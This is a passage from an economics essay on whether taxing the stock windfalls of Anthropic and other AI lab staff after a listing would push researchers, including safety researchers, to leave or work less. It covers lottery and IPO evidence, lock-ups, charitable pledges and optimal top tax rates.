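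A fixed target also makes the income effect as strong as it can be, because lower pay then always means more work. Most people's targets are more flexible. The researcher with $8 million may decide that is enough if another year brings $1.2 million instead of $2 million.

Suppose instead that her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth. If she owns W and another year's work pays w, that year adds roughly

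w / W

to her satisfaction. A tax at rate t on her existing shares raises this to w / ((1 − t)W), so another year becomes more worthwhile. The same tax on her future pay lowers it to (1 − t)w / W. A tax on both leaves it unchanged. In this case, the income effect is the larger one only when the tax takes a bigger share of what she already owns than of what she has yet to earn.

For someone with $60 million, another $2 million adds only about 3%, so she is probably working for reasons other than money. But if $20 million of her $60 million is stock that vests over the next two years, she earns $10 million a year by staying. A 40% tax on stock as it vests would take $4 million of that each year and make it easier for her to quit.

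### What lottery winners do

A lottery prize makes people richer without changing what their work pays, so it isolates the income effect. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age and compared only players whose prize size was random. In one lottery, for example, first-round winners drew a second ticket that set their prize.

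Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners' pre-tax earnings fell immediately by about 1.1% of the prize per year, and that the drop lasted more than ten years. A prize of one million kronor (about $140,000) shortened the working week by 1.3 hours and reduced the share of winners in work by two percentage points. Winners were no more likely to change employer or occupation. They also earned less from self-employment, so the money doesn't seem to have turned many of them into founders.

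American lottery winners reduce their earnings more than Swedish winners do. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, compared the earnings of state lottery winners before and after they won. An extra dollar of unearned income in a given year reduced household earnings by about 50 cents. For every $100 of prize money, earnings fell by $2.30 a year on average, by $1.30 in the poorest quarter of households and by $3.10 in the richest quarter. The American response is larger partly because the figures include both spouses' earnings, but Golosov and colleagues still found a clear gap when they measured earnings and prizes in comparable ways.

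These figures also suggest how much more people might work if a windfall were taxed. If the researcher with $15 million lost $6 million of it to tax, she would earn $66,000 more a year on the Swedish estimate and $186,000 more on the estimate for high-income Americans, which is a substantial amount of work for someone with a salary in the hundreds of thousands.

These estimates don't work for larger fortunes. Applying them to Anthropic's mean award of $43.9 million gives a fall in earnings of $480,000 to $1.4 million a year, which is more than many researchers' salaries, and nobody can cut their earnings below zero. The lottery prizes were also much smaller than these awards. One of the Swedish lotteries paid up to 50,000 kronor a month for as long as 50 years, which was worth about $2.6 million.

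AI researchers differ from lottery winners in several other ways. The Swedish players were 49 on average, and most groups of them had less education than other Swedes of the same age and sex. Two further differences suggest that researchers will respond less to sudden wealth. A researcher who chose a demanding field out of interest may enjoy the work more than the average lottery player does, and so give up less of it. A researcher with unvested stock could also lose millions by resigning, while a lottery winner who resigns keeps the whole prize.

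However, Swedish lottery winners mostly cut back by working slightly shorter weeks, which may be harder for AI researchers. A laboratory that is racing its rivals may not let a senior researcher work four days a week, so someone who wants to work less may have to choose between a full-time job and none. Researchers also became rich at the same time as their colleagues, so those who want to start a company may find partners and investors at work, while a lottery winner has to look for them.

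### Inventors after a stock market listing

Stock market listings offer evidence on skilled people who become rich through their own work. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that completed a listing with others that applied for one and then withdrew. Comparing the same company before and after it lists would be misleading, because companies often list just after a breakthrough that they are unlikely to repeat soon.

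Companies that withdraw may be weaker, so Bernstein used stock market movements to correct for this. If the Nasdaq falls in the two months after a company applies to list, the company is much more likely to withdraw. Luck therefore partly determined which of the companies that applied in the same year went public. Market movements outside those two months had no effect on later innovation, which supports the idea that the listing itself caused the difference.

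In the five years after the companies listed, their patents received about 40% fewer citations, though the number of patents didn't change. Important inventors were more likely to leave, and the companies produced more spin-offs. The companies also hired new inventors and bought other firms for their technology. Within five years, almost a third of their patents came from acquisitions, and the acquired patents were better than those the companies now produced themselves.

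Going public made inventors about 18% more likely to leave their company, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%, according to a Stanford University summary of an earlier draft (Andrews, 2013). The summary covers nearly 2,000 companies that applied to list between 1985 and 2003.

Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020), in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation*, applied the same method to American census records, which cover all employees and not just inventors. A completed listing raised the rate at which employees left for senior jobs at start-ups by more than five percentage points. The effect was strongest in high-tech companies and among younger and better-paid employees, the groups most like AI researchers. The direction of the effect agrees with Bernstein's finding, but its size is doubtful, because on average only 2.3% of employees at companies that applied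 to list left for such jobs within three years.

#### Wealth or cautious managers?

Andrews mentions sudden wealth, an obvious explanation for the departures, but Bernstein puts more weight on changes in management. Executives of a listed company have to satisfy outside shareholders and may avoid projects that are risky or hard to explain.

To test this, he compared companies whose chief executive also chaired the board with those that had a separate chair, where the chief executive usually has less protection from shareholders. Innovation fell much more at companies with a separate chair, and their inventors were more likely to leave. There is no obvious reason why staff at those companies would have become richer than staff at the others, so the difference suggests management matters.

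The number of patents stayed steady, which also suggests that wealth did not make people slow down. If it had, they should have produced fewer patents as well as less original ones, though new recruits may have made up the difference. Babina and colleagues also favour an explanation based on management. They found that listed companies expanded into industries outside their main business, and they suspect that the companies gave employees less freedom to experiment. Existing staff may also have left because of pay, since listing increased the raises that new recruits got on joining but not the pay growth of existing staff.

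A tax on the windfall would affect only the part of the loss that wealth causes. It wouldn't change management decisions, such as a cautious board's refusal to approve risky research. If management is the main cause, taxing Anthropic's staff more heavily would keep few researchers from leaving, and protecting their freedom to choose projects might keep more.

The results also do not show that listings reduce innovation overall. Bernstein pointed out in *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that he had studied only what happens after a company lists. The prospect of a listing may encourage people to start innovative companies, and a heavy tax on the proceeds could weaken that encouragement.

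### Cashing out before a listing

Employees at the companies Bernstein studied probably had few chances to sell shares before a listing, whereas AI staff have had several. Most of the cash that OpenAI's employees had made this way came from a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025. Wilson reports that in June 2026, as OpenAI filed draft papers for its own listing, it began planning another sale at a valuation of $730 billion.

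Anthropic held its first sale in May 2025, after a valuation of $58 billion, and its second early in 2026, after a funding round that valued the company at $350 billion.

A tender offer gives some people enough cash to quit, but it also removes a reason for quitting, because staff no longer have to leave a private company to get pay they can spend. Wilson describes the second effect as an advantage for employers, whose staff may otherwise be rich on paper for years and unable to buy a house. There seems to be no public count of how many sellers at either company later left, so it isn't clear which effect was larger.

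Anthropic's value rose about 26-fold between May 2025 and its listing at roughly $1.5 trillion. Someone who sold $2 million of shares in the first sale therefore gave up as much as $50 million, although dilution would reduce that figure. Their colleagues have seen this and may hold on to more of their shares. But holding shares doesn't require staying in the job, because employees who leave generally keep their vested stock.

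### Anthropic's lock-ups

Most of the $232 billion in awards held by Anthropic's staff is still hard to sell. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day, worth about $31 billion at that day's closing price. Further releases of 303 million to 353 million shares follow on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, and another 1.7 billion shares can be sold after the company reports its 2026 results. These later totals seem to include investors' shares too.

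Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven founders sold about $280 million of stock in the listing. That was only about 1.4% of a founder's stake, but 28 times the retirement target in the example above.

Other staff must wait longer. The table shows how the limits on staff sales affect the researcher with a $10 million target, ignoring tax and changes in the share price.

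| Vested shares | Can sell on the first day (10%) | Can sell after the 2026 results (45% in total) | Can sell by mid-May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $0.8 million | $3.6 million | $8 million |
| $15 million | $1.5 million | $6.8 million | $15 million |
| $60 million | $6 million | $27 million | $60 million |

Even with $60 million in shares, she couldn't turn $10 million into cash before the results come out in early 2027. With $15 million, she has to wait until the lock-up ends.

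The lock-up restricts sales but doesn't stop anyone from resigning. A researcher could leave now, live on the first 10% and sell the rest later. But her retirement would then depend on a volatile share price, and many people will prefer to keep their salary until they can sell. Any wave of retirements is therefore more likely in the spring of 2027 than in December 2026.

### Who left around the listing?

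Three well-known people left the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, in the weeks before the company's stock market listing. *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, gives the dates. Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version, left on October 23. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer, announced his departure the next day. Cat Wu, who led the product, left on October 30 and joined OpenAI.

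All three praised Anthropic, and none gave a specific reason. Morris joked that he would finally have time to play the video game *GTA 6*. Shihipar plans a break before starting something new, according to EconoTimes' *Thariq Says He Left Anthropic After More Than a Year* (2026).

Tom Blomfield also left a few days after the listing. Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026) reports that he had announced in July that he was joining Anthropic to work on computing capacity. Under an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, little of his stock could have vested, so newly sellable shares probably don't explain his departure.

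Morris's and Shihipar's cases are consistent with the idea that wealth lets people rest, but tired engineers with ordinary savings might do the same. Wu's case fits the idea poorly, because she immediately took another demanding job at OpenAI. She had also left Anthropic in July 2025, when she and her colleague Boris Cherny joined the programming company Cursor, but they returned two weeks later. OpenAI may have made her a better offer, but the terms of her move aren't public.

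Anthropic has 5,300 people, so four departures are almost no evidence of a wider pattern. If 10% of its staff left in an ordinary year, it would lose about 44 people a month even without a listing. Journalists are also more likely to notice a departure when the person is famous or the company is in the news.

### What would show an exodus

Most shares are still locked up, so nobody can yet answer Palazzolo's question about whether the listing will lead to an exodus. Anthropic could answer it in the second half of 2027 using records it already keeps, especially monthly departures grouped by job, hiring date, and the value of vested and unvested stock. If wealth drives people out, departures should rise after the 2026 results and again in mid-May, mainly among people with a lot of vested stock and little left to vest.

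Richer employees have usually been at the company longer, and people often leave after a few years anyway. Anthropic could separate the effect of wealth from that of length of service by comparing people it hired just before and just after a funding round. Its valuation more than doubled in the May 2026 round, so a grant of the same dollar value included about two and a half times as many shares shortly before that round as afterwards. The two groups have similar jobs and almost the same length of service, but the earlier hires are much richer. The earlier hires would also lose more unvested stock by leaving, so the comparison would work best once most of both groups' first grants have vested.

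OpenAI could serve as a comparison while it remains private, since its staff do similar work in the same city. But its share sales have already made many employees rich, which makes the comparison less useful, and it will become less useful still if OpenAI goes public soon.

Counting departures would still miss people who stay but do less. Bernstein found the largest drop in quality among inventors who stayed. A laboratory could look for the same pattern in its researchers' experiments, code and internal reports, though AI now writes so much code that the amount each person produces is a poor measure of effort. The number of serious problems found in new models might be a better measure for safety teams.

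Where people go after leaving matters as much as how many leave. The field loses the skills of those who retire but keeps the skills of those who move to a rival laboratory. Others start companies, as inventors often did after the stock market listings that Bernstein studied. Joe Benton and Josh Engels left Anthropic and Google for independent AI safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

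Sudden wealth can also pay for research by other people. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its programme for donating shares and have pledged an estimated $23 billion of stock. Some of this money could support safety researchers outside the laboratories, including former colleagues of the donors. A 40% tax that keeps the researcher with $15 million at work for another six months also takes $6 million that she might have given to an outside research group or used to start one. If she had planned to spend that money on a house, the field would gain six months of her work without losing any funding.

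## What besides pay keeps AI safety researchers in their jobs?

A researcher who could retire on $60 million but keeps working must be getting something from the job besides money, perhaps interesting problems, good colleagues, access to computing power, or the belief that the work makes AI less dangerous. These benefits can't be taxed, so they should make researchers less sensitive to a tax on their pay. The size of this effect depends on how much pay a researcher would give up for the benefits and whether another employer offers them too.

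### Scientists who accept lower pay

Comparing the salaries of different scientists is misleading, because the best ones tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing the offers each scientist received from several employers. He asked biologists finishing research fellowships at leading universities and medical centres about the salary in each offer, whether it included stock options, and whether the employer would let them publish their findings. The salary analysis covers 123 offers, which averaged a little over $60,000 a year.

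When Stern compared each biologist's job offers with one another, the jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less. Differences in stock options, bonuses and promotion prospects didn't explain the gap. Comparing all the biologists' offers together showed almost no relationship between salary and permission to publish, because employers who allow publishing also tend to hire more able scientists.

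Employers may benefit from publishing as well, since scientists who take part in open research hear about discoveries sooner. If an employer shares that benefit with its staff, jobs that allow publishing should pay more. In simplified form, Stern's model is

difference in pay = r × G − V

where G is the employer's gain from allowing publication, r is the share of it that goes to staff, and V is the pay that scientists would give up in order to publish. The measured difference was about −25%, so V must be at least 25% of pay, and more if employers shared any of their gain.

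The estimate depends on at most a dozen job offers that didn't allow publishing, since more than 90% did. The discount was smaller and only marginally significant among jobs outside universities. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* appeared in a journal in 2004 with the same conclusion.

Later research found that scientists differ a great deal in how much they value publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for virtually any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates from top institutions who thought highly of their own ability wanted the most extra pay to give up publishing. They also wanted higher pay than other candidates when the job allowed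 publishing, so an employer can't expect to hire the best people cheaply by offering that freedom.

People also choose employers that suit them. Roach and Sauermann had found earlier, in *A taste for science?* (2010), that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary and resources, and less about science, than those who preferred universities. Within industry, scientists who do basic research have similar earnings over their careers to those who do applied research (Agarwal and Ohyama, 2012). This is some evidence that scientists don't accept much lower pay for more academic work, although it compares different people, which is the weakness Stern was trying to avoid.

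There seems to be no similar study of AI safety researchers. Freedom to publish may matter less to them than preventing a disaster, and someone who fears one might accept a pay cut much larger than 25%.

### How big a tax could a sense of purpose offset?

Suppose a safety researcher values the purpose of her laboratory job as much as Stern's biologists valued publishing. She could earn the same pay writing ordinary software, which she would find pointless. Her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her pay after tax, and on that scale Stern's estimate is 0.27. If a levy on AI pay alone raises her marginal rate from τ to τ′, and all her pay falls under that rate, she stays as long as

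0.27 > ln[(1 − τ) / (1 − τ′)]

A rise from 53% to 63% gives 0.24 on the right-hand side, so she barely stays. A rise of 12 points gives 0.29, and she leaves. Someone who doesn't care about the purpose of the work would leave after any rise.

A general income tax that took the same share of both salaries would not change a safety researcher's choice between staying at a laboratory and taking another job. If the other job were at a safety non-profit, it would also give her a sense of purpose, so purpose would keep her in the field but not at the laboratory.

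### Pay at laboratories and elsewhere

In August 2026, Anthropic was offering base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a fairly senior grade (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). If salary were the only difference, a non-profit could pay a quarter less than the middle of that range, about $272,000, and still be competitive for anyone with the same preferences as Stern's biologists.

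But non-profits, universities and government institutes have no shares to give. In the earlier example, a laboratory pays $2 million a year, including stock, and a non-profit pays $300,000. A researcher who chooses the non-profit gives up 85% of her pay, a gap of 1.9 on the logarithmic scale, or about seven times Stern's estimate. The gap also widens whenever the laboratory's share price rises, even if salaries stay the same.

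These two salaries are only examples. There seems to be no public comparison of the offers that one safety researcher gets from a laboratory, a non-profit, a university and a government institute. Repeating Stern's survey with safety researchers would provide this useful comparison, and it would be easy to do because they often apply to several of these employers at once.

A tax on very high incomes only slightly narrows the pay gap between the laboratory and the non-profit. At a flat 53% tax rate, a researcher would keep $940,000 of a $2 million salary at the laboratory, or $141,000 of a $300,000 salary at the non-profit. Ten extra points on income above $1 million would cost her $100,000 at the laboratory and nothing at the non-profit, but she would still keep about six times as much at the laboratory. Most people who would turn down $840,000 would also turn down $940,000, and they have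 probably left already or never joined.

### Money and mission at Anthropic

According to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that responsible behaviour helps his company recruit. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says a rival often copies it after hearing this about five times.

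If he is right, responsible practices let a laboratory hire some people for less than a rival would need to pay, much as permission to publish does. The laboratory loses that advantage once the rival adopts similar practices. But this is an employer's account of its own appeal, and new hires have a reason to tell the chief executive that the mission mattered more to them than the stock.

Amodei has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons. *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) describes how the company asks candidates about their motives. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Two former employees said the question was not part of earlier interviews, although candidates were describing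 it online in 2025.

The question is a weak test because applicants can learn the answer the company wants. Some pay thousands of dollars for private coaching before their interviews. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, that they had admitted to the interviewer they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay may reveal more about why people work there. If rivals offer more, applicants who care mainly about money will go to them, and those who accept Anthropic's first offer are giving up money. But once Anthropic's shares were expected to rise sharply, its first offer could have been the best available even for someone who cared only about money.

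Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in 2025 with very large offers, which suggests that top researchers are not indifferent to money. But if a company has to offer someone many times their current pay to get them to move, a much smaller difference, such as a tax of a few percentage points, probably won't move them.

The mix of motives has probably changed as Anthropic has grown. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as its staff grew past 5,000. Some prominent safety researchers outside the company now see it as a threat, so its mission may repel some of the people it once attracted.

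Early employees hold the largest fortunes, so they would owe the most under a windfall tax. If they are also the most committed to safety, they would be among the least likely to leave because of it. The tax would then have more effect on the decisions of recent hires, who have smaller fortunes but may care more about money.

### Resignations over safety

Fear of what AI might do can lead a researcher to stay at a laboratory or to leave it. Nolan reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees told her that personal conflict between Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also contributed.

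In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. In its exit papers, the company threatened to take away the vested equity of anyone who refused. By his own account, Kokotajlo's equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, giving up his equity, because he thought pressure to win the AI race would lead companies to cut corners on safety. *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had worked there for four months and that none of his stock would vest until six months. The size of his grant isn't public. If it had been $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, two more months would have brought him $500,000. Since he gave up his equity on principle, he is unlikely to have been weighing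 up a ten-point tax.

But Coxon is a single case, and not a typical one. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could afford the sacrifice better than most 27-year-olds. He had worked on training models at both companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), so he wasn't a safety researcher in the narrow sense. He became famous partly because of what he gave up. Mills notes that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Nobody knows how many people have the same worries but are staying until more of their stock vests.

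The same worries lead other researchers to stay. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A person who believes this can resign to warn the public or stay to work on a plan, and income tax has little to do with either choice.

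Taxes can still change the financial cost of resigning. In the $4 million example, Coxon would have kept $235,000 of the $500,000 at a tax rate of 53%, and $185,000 at 63%, so leaving before the stock vests costs $50,000 less at the higher rate. A tax on savings makes resigning harder because it leaves people with less to live on after they quit. A heavy tax on vested shares might therefore keep a few worried researchers in their jobs who would otherwise have resigned and spoken out, which would have both good and bad effects on safety.

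### Would generous people mind a tax?

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its programme for donating shares, and its seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to charity. People who plan to give so much away might still care about a tax.

Staff have pledged an estimated $23 billion of stock, about 9% of the value of all staff awards at the $95 share price used in the estimate. If the participants hold half of the awards, they have pledged about 17% of their holdings on average, so the typical participant is still keeping most of the money. These percentages are rough because the awards only approximate what staff own.

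The founders have promised far more, but the company describes their pledges as voluntary and revocable in its own filing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). They have not decided when they will give the money or to whom. Many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, expects Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually, but says that very rich people tend to give little at first.

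Even if they all keep their promises, a gift differs from a tax because the donor chooses where the money goes and, in this case, the company adds to it. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gives three shares for every share its longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share newer staff pledge. The estimated $53 billion match on $23 billion of pledges implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate.

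If an employee has equity worth E and pledges a share s of it, the company matches each dollar with m dollars, and a levy first takes a share t of the equity, then

charities receive = (1 + m) × s × (1 − t) × E

If a researcher has $10 million of equity and pledges half of it with a 3-for-1 match, charities get $20 million. If a levy first takes half of her equity, charities get $10 million. The table also shows a 50% tax that exempts whatever she gives away.

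| | No levy | Levy takes half of all equity | 50% tax that exempts gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charities receive | $20 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| She keeps | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Government receives | nothing | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Company's match | $15 million | $7.5 million | $15 million |

The levy on all equity raises $5 million for the government and costs charities $10 million. Anthropic's other shareholders gain $7.5 million, because the company pays the match in its own stock and now has less to match. (Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the match as a cost that prospective investors had to consider.) If she cares mainly about the good the money does, she will object unless she thinks the government's $5 million does as much good as the charities' $10 million. With a 1-for-1 match, charities would lose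 only $5 million, and she might not mind.

Exempting gifts from the tax removes the problem and makes giving more attractive. For each dollar she doesn't spend on herself, charity gets $4 without a tax and $8 with a 50% tax on everything she doesn't give, because under the tax she would need two dollars of equity to spend one. American income tax already lets people deduct gifts to charity, up to a share of each year's income.

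#### Donors may be more sensitive to tax

Earlier examples assumed that each extra dollar means less to people as they get richer, which is a good description of spending on oneself.

A researcher committed to giving may value each extra dollar nearly as much as the one before, because her hundredth million can buy malaria nets for people who need them as badly as those her first million helped. Suppose another year at the laboratory brings her $2 million of stock and she pledges half of it, with a 3-for-1 match, so that charity receives $4 million. A levy that halves her stock would cut that to $2 million. A selfish colleague with the same fortune may mind the levy less because he feels he already has enough. She could therefore be more likely to quit than he is, especially if she has been staying in a job she dislikes in order to give.

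This applies only to people who work in order to donate. If a safety researcher believes her research does far more good than her donations, a levy on her stock takes away the less important reason for staying. She might also vote for a levy on everybody in her position, since the revenue from thousands of rich employees could do more good than her own gifts. But she might still work less hard once it applied.

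#### The founders' pledge

At the listing price, a founder who gave away 80% of their stake would keep about $4 billion. If a levy first took half of the stake, and the founder gave away 80% of the rest, they would keep about $2 billion. The founder could live the same way on either sum, but the charities would get $8 billion instead of $16 billion.

Since the pledge is revocable, a founder could also decide that the tax counts towards it. Half of the stake would then go to the government and 30%, or $6 billion, to charity, for the same total of 80%. The founder would still have $4 billion. A tax on people who have already promised to give their wealth away may therefore take much of its revenue from charities and very little from the founders' own spending.

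Founders also dislike taxes on their shares because they could lose control of their companies, a risk that Mark Zuckerberg's deal with Meta protected him from. Anthropic's founders face less of this risk. Sataua reports that together they hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and that each founder has a say in how it votes as long as they keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. A founder could give away 98% of their stake, or pay nearly as much in tax, without losing that say.

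### Money for safety work elsewhere

At $95 a share, the staff's pledges and the match come to about $76 billion, not counting the founders' pledges or the company's own Public Benefit Fund. If 1% of that went to safety research outside the laboratories, and each researcher cost $500,000 a year including overheads, it would pay for about 1,500 researcher-years. A levy that halved the pledged stock would cut that to about 750.

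These jobs would also give safety researchers an alternative to the laboratories. A non-profit with more money can narrow the pay gap by raising salaries, and can buy more computing power. A researcher who distrusts her employer could then quit without leaving the field. If a levy cut those donations, it could keep some people at the laboratories because they had fewer good alternatives.

Donations from Anthropic's staff could create a conflict of interest. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's safety policy, updated in February 2026, required outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, pointed out that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviewing.

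METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has turned down donations to protect its independence. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large laboratories. Groups that campaign to stop AI development, such as PauseAI, will probably receive little money from people whose donations depend on Anthropic's share price.

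## Does society lose when highly paid AI work is discouraged?

If a tax leads an AI researcher to work less, she earns less and the government collects less tax from her. Other people may also gain or lose from the work she doesn't do. The standard formula for taxing high incomes includes the lost tax revenue but leaves out these effects on other people.

### How high could the top rate go?

Suppose a tax bracket starts at $1 million a year and the people in it earn $3 million on average. Raising the top rate by one percentage point would bring in an average of $20,000 more from each of them if they changed nothing, because $2 million of their income is in that bracket. But they would keep less of each extra dollar, so they would earn a little less. The table uses an elasticity of 0.25.

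| Top rate before the rise | Extra tax if nobody responds | Fall in income | Tax lost on that income | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 | $12,500 |
| 72.7% | $20,000 | $27,500 | $20,000 | none |
| 80% | $20,000 | $37,500 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |

Revenue peaks where the gain and the loss are equal, at

τ = 1 / (1 + a × e)

where e is the elasticity and a is the average income in the bracket divided by the part of it above the threshold. Here a is 3/2, or 1.5, which is also about right for the United States. A higher a means a thinner top, with few incomes far above the threshold and therefore less to collect. With a at 1.5 and e at 0.25, the best rate is about 73%.

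This rate covers all taxes on income together, so it should be compared with the 53% that top earners in California already pay on wages. The result depends heavily on e. If e is 1.09, the estimate for patents by American inventors in companies, revenue would peak at a tax rate of 38%.

The rate that raises the most money is the best one only if society places no value on an extra dollar for the very rich. In lecture slides, Kleven (2022) gives a version that allows for some value, g:

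τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

Economists usually set g, the social value of an extra dollar for the earner relative to a dollar of government revenue, close to zero for top earners. That may be wrong for an AI employee who gives half of every extra dollar to charity. If the charity does as much good with the money as the government would, g is at least 0.5 and the best tax rate falls to 57% or less.

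Kleven's slides also point out the formula's one strong assumption, that top earners affect other people only through the tax they pay.

### When high pay rewards ideas

Any number of people can use an idea at once, but not a machine or an hour of a manager's time. *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2022) models what this means for taxes. In the model, entrepreneurs turn basic research into products that raise everyone's income. A government can subsidise basic research, but it would struggle to subsidise the invention of Uber or Amazon in advance. The incentive to create such products has to come from the prospect of a very high income, and taxing top incomes reduces it.

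If managers' effort is left out, the model gives

national income ∝ (1 − τ)^(γ × e)

where γ measures how much ideas matter. Doubling the stock of ideas multiplies national income by 2^γ.

Suppose γ is 0.5, e is 0.2 and the government cuts the top rate from 75% to 50%. Entrepreneurs now keep twice as much of each extra dollar, so they work 15% harder, and national income eventually rises by 7%. About a tenth of national income falls in the top bracket, so the tax cut costs 2.5% of national income. If the bottom 90% of people bear that whole cost, they lose 2.8% of their income but gain 7% from the rise in national income, so they still come out ahead.

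The full model includes managers and gives these rates when e is 0.2.

| Importance of ideas (γ) | Top rate that raises the most revenue | Top rate that is best for workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 9% |
| 1 | 45% | −43% |

Workers prefer the lower rates because they lose wages when there are fewer ideas, while the government loses only the tax on those wages. In the last row, workers would do best if the government subsidised top earners.

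Jones says he isn't trying to estimate the best rate, and his results vary too much to provide one. With γ at 0.5, the best rate for workers falls from 50% to −26% as e rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The evidence on γ is so imprecise that he considers values from 0.125 to 1. The gains also arrive in the long run, whereas the government loses the revenue immediately. But his argument shows that the standard formula can give a rate that is far too high for people whose ideas spread widely.

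The argument fits AI in one way, because a better training method can improve a product that millions of people use. But the assumption that everyone's income rises in proportion may not hold for AI. In Jackson and Kanik's model (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026), total output grows, but wages fall for workers whom AI can replace and rise faster than output for the people who build AI. A 7% gain in national income could then leave many workers worse off unless the government taxed the winners. Jackson and Kanik find that taxing AI builders can compensate the losers without reducing output. However, they assume that everyone works the same amount whatever the tax, which is hard to accept given the evidence on inventors.

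### Spillovers that help or hurt

Top earners can also make money at other people's expense, for example by lobbying for favourable rules or by bargaining for a bigger share of what a company already earns. Kleven (2025), in *Externalities and the Taxation of Top Earners*, therefore allows the spillover to be positive or negative and doesn't assume any particular cause. When top earners affect everyone below them but not each other, his formula can be written as

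τ = 1 / (1 + a × e) − [a × e / (1 + a × e)] × x × v

The first part is the standard result. In the second part, x is the change in other people's total earnings when top earners make one more dollar, and v is what a dollar of those earnings is worth to society.

Kleven sets a at 1.5 and e at 0.4, which gives a standard rate of 62.5%. He estimates that a 1% rise in top earnings raises other people's earnings by 0.11%. Other Americans earn about four times as much in total as the top 1%, so each extra dollar earned at the top raises their earnings by about 44 cents (x). Each extra dollar those others earn is worth about 80 cents: 31.5 cents in tax and 49 cents in benefit to the worker after subtracting the cost of extra effort. Counting these gains lowers the best rate by 13 points, to about 49%.

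Kleven concludes that the best top tax rate is below the standard result but slightly above today's 46.1% in an average American state. California's 53% is already higher than his best rate.

The 0.11 comes from the research on Swedish wealth taxes by Jakobsen, Kleven and others. In the draft Kleven used, a one-point rise in the tax reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by 1.76% and the economy's value added by 0.13%. Emigrants kept some of their Swedish income, and the country lost 67.8% of it. The elasticity is therefore

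0.13 / (0.678 × 1.76) ≈ 0.11

The later version of the Swedish study puts the fall in value added at 0.10%. Using that number and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged gives an elasticity of about 0.08 and raises the best American rate to about 52%. Kleven himself calls the calculation a proof of concept. Most of the Swedish effect came from owners closing their firms, which is a poor guide to what happens when a salaried researcher works less.

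If top earners helped only each other, the spillover would lower the best tax rate much less. With the same elasticity of 0.11, the rate would fall to about 60%, because the formula gives no weight to top earners' own gains.

Some models treat inequality itself as a harm that top incomes impose on everyone, which can justify very high tax rates. Berggren (2026), in *Inequality Externalities and Optimal Top Taxation with Endogenous Entrepreneurship*, finds that the case for such rates weakens or even reverses when high taxes can discourage people from starting companies.

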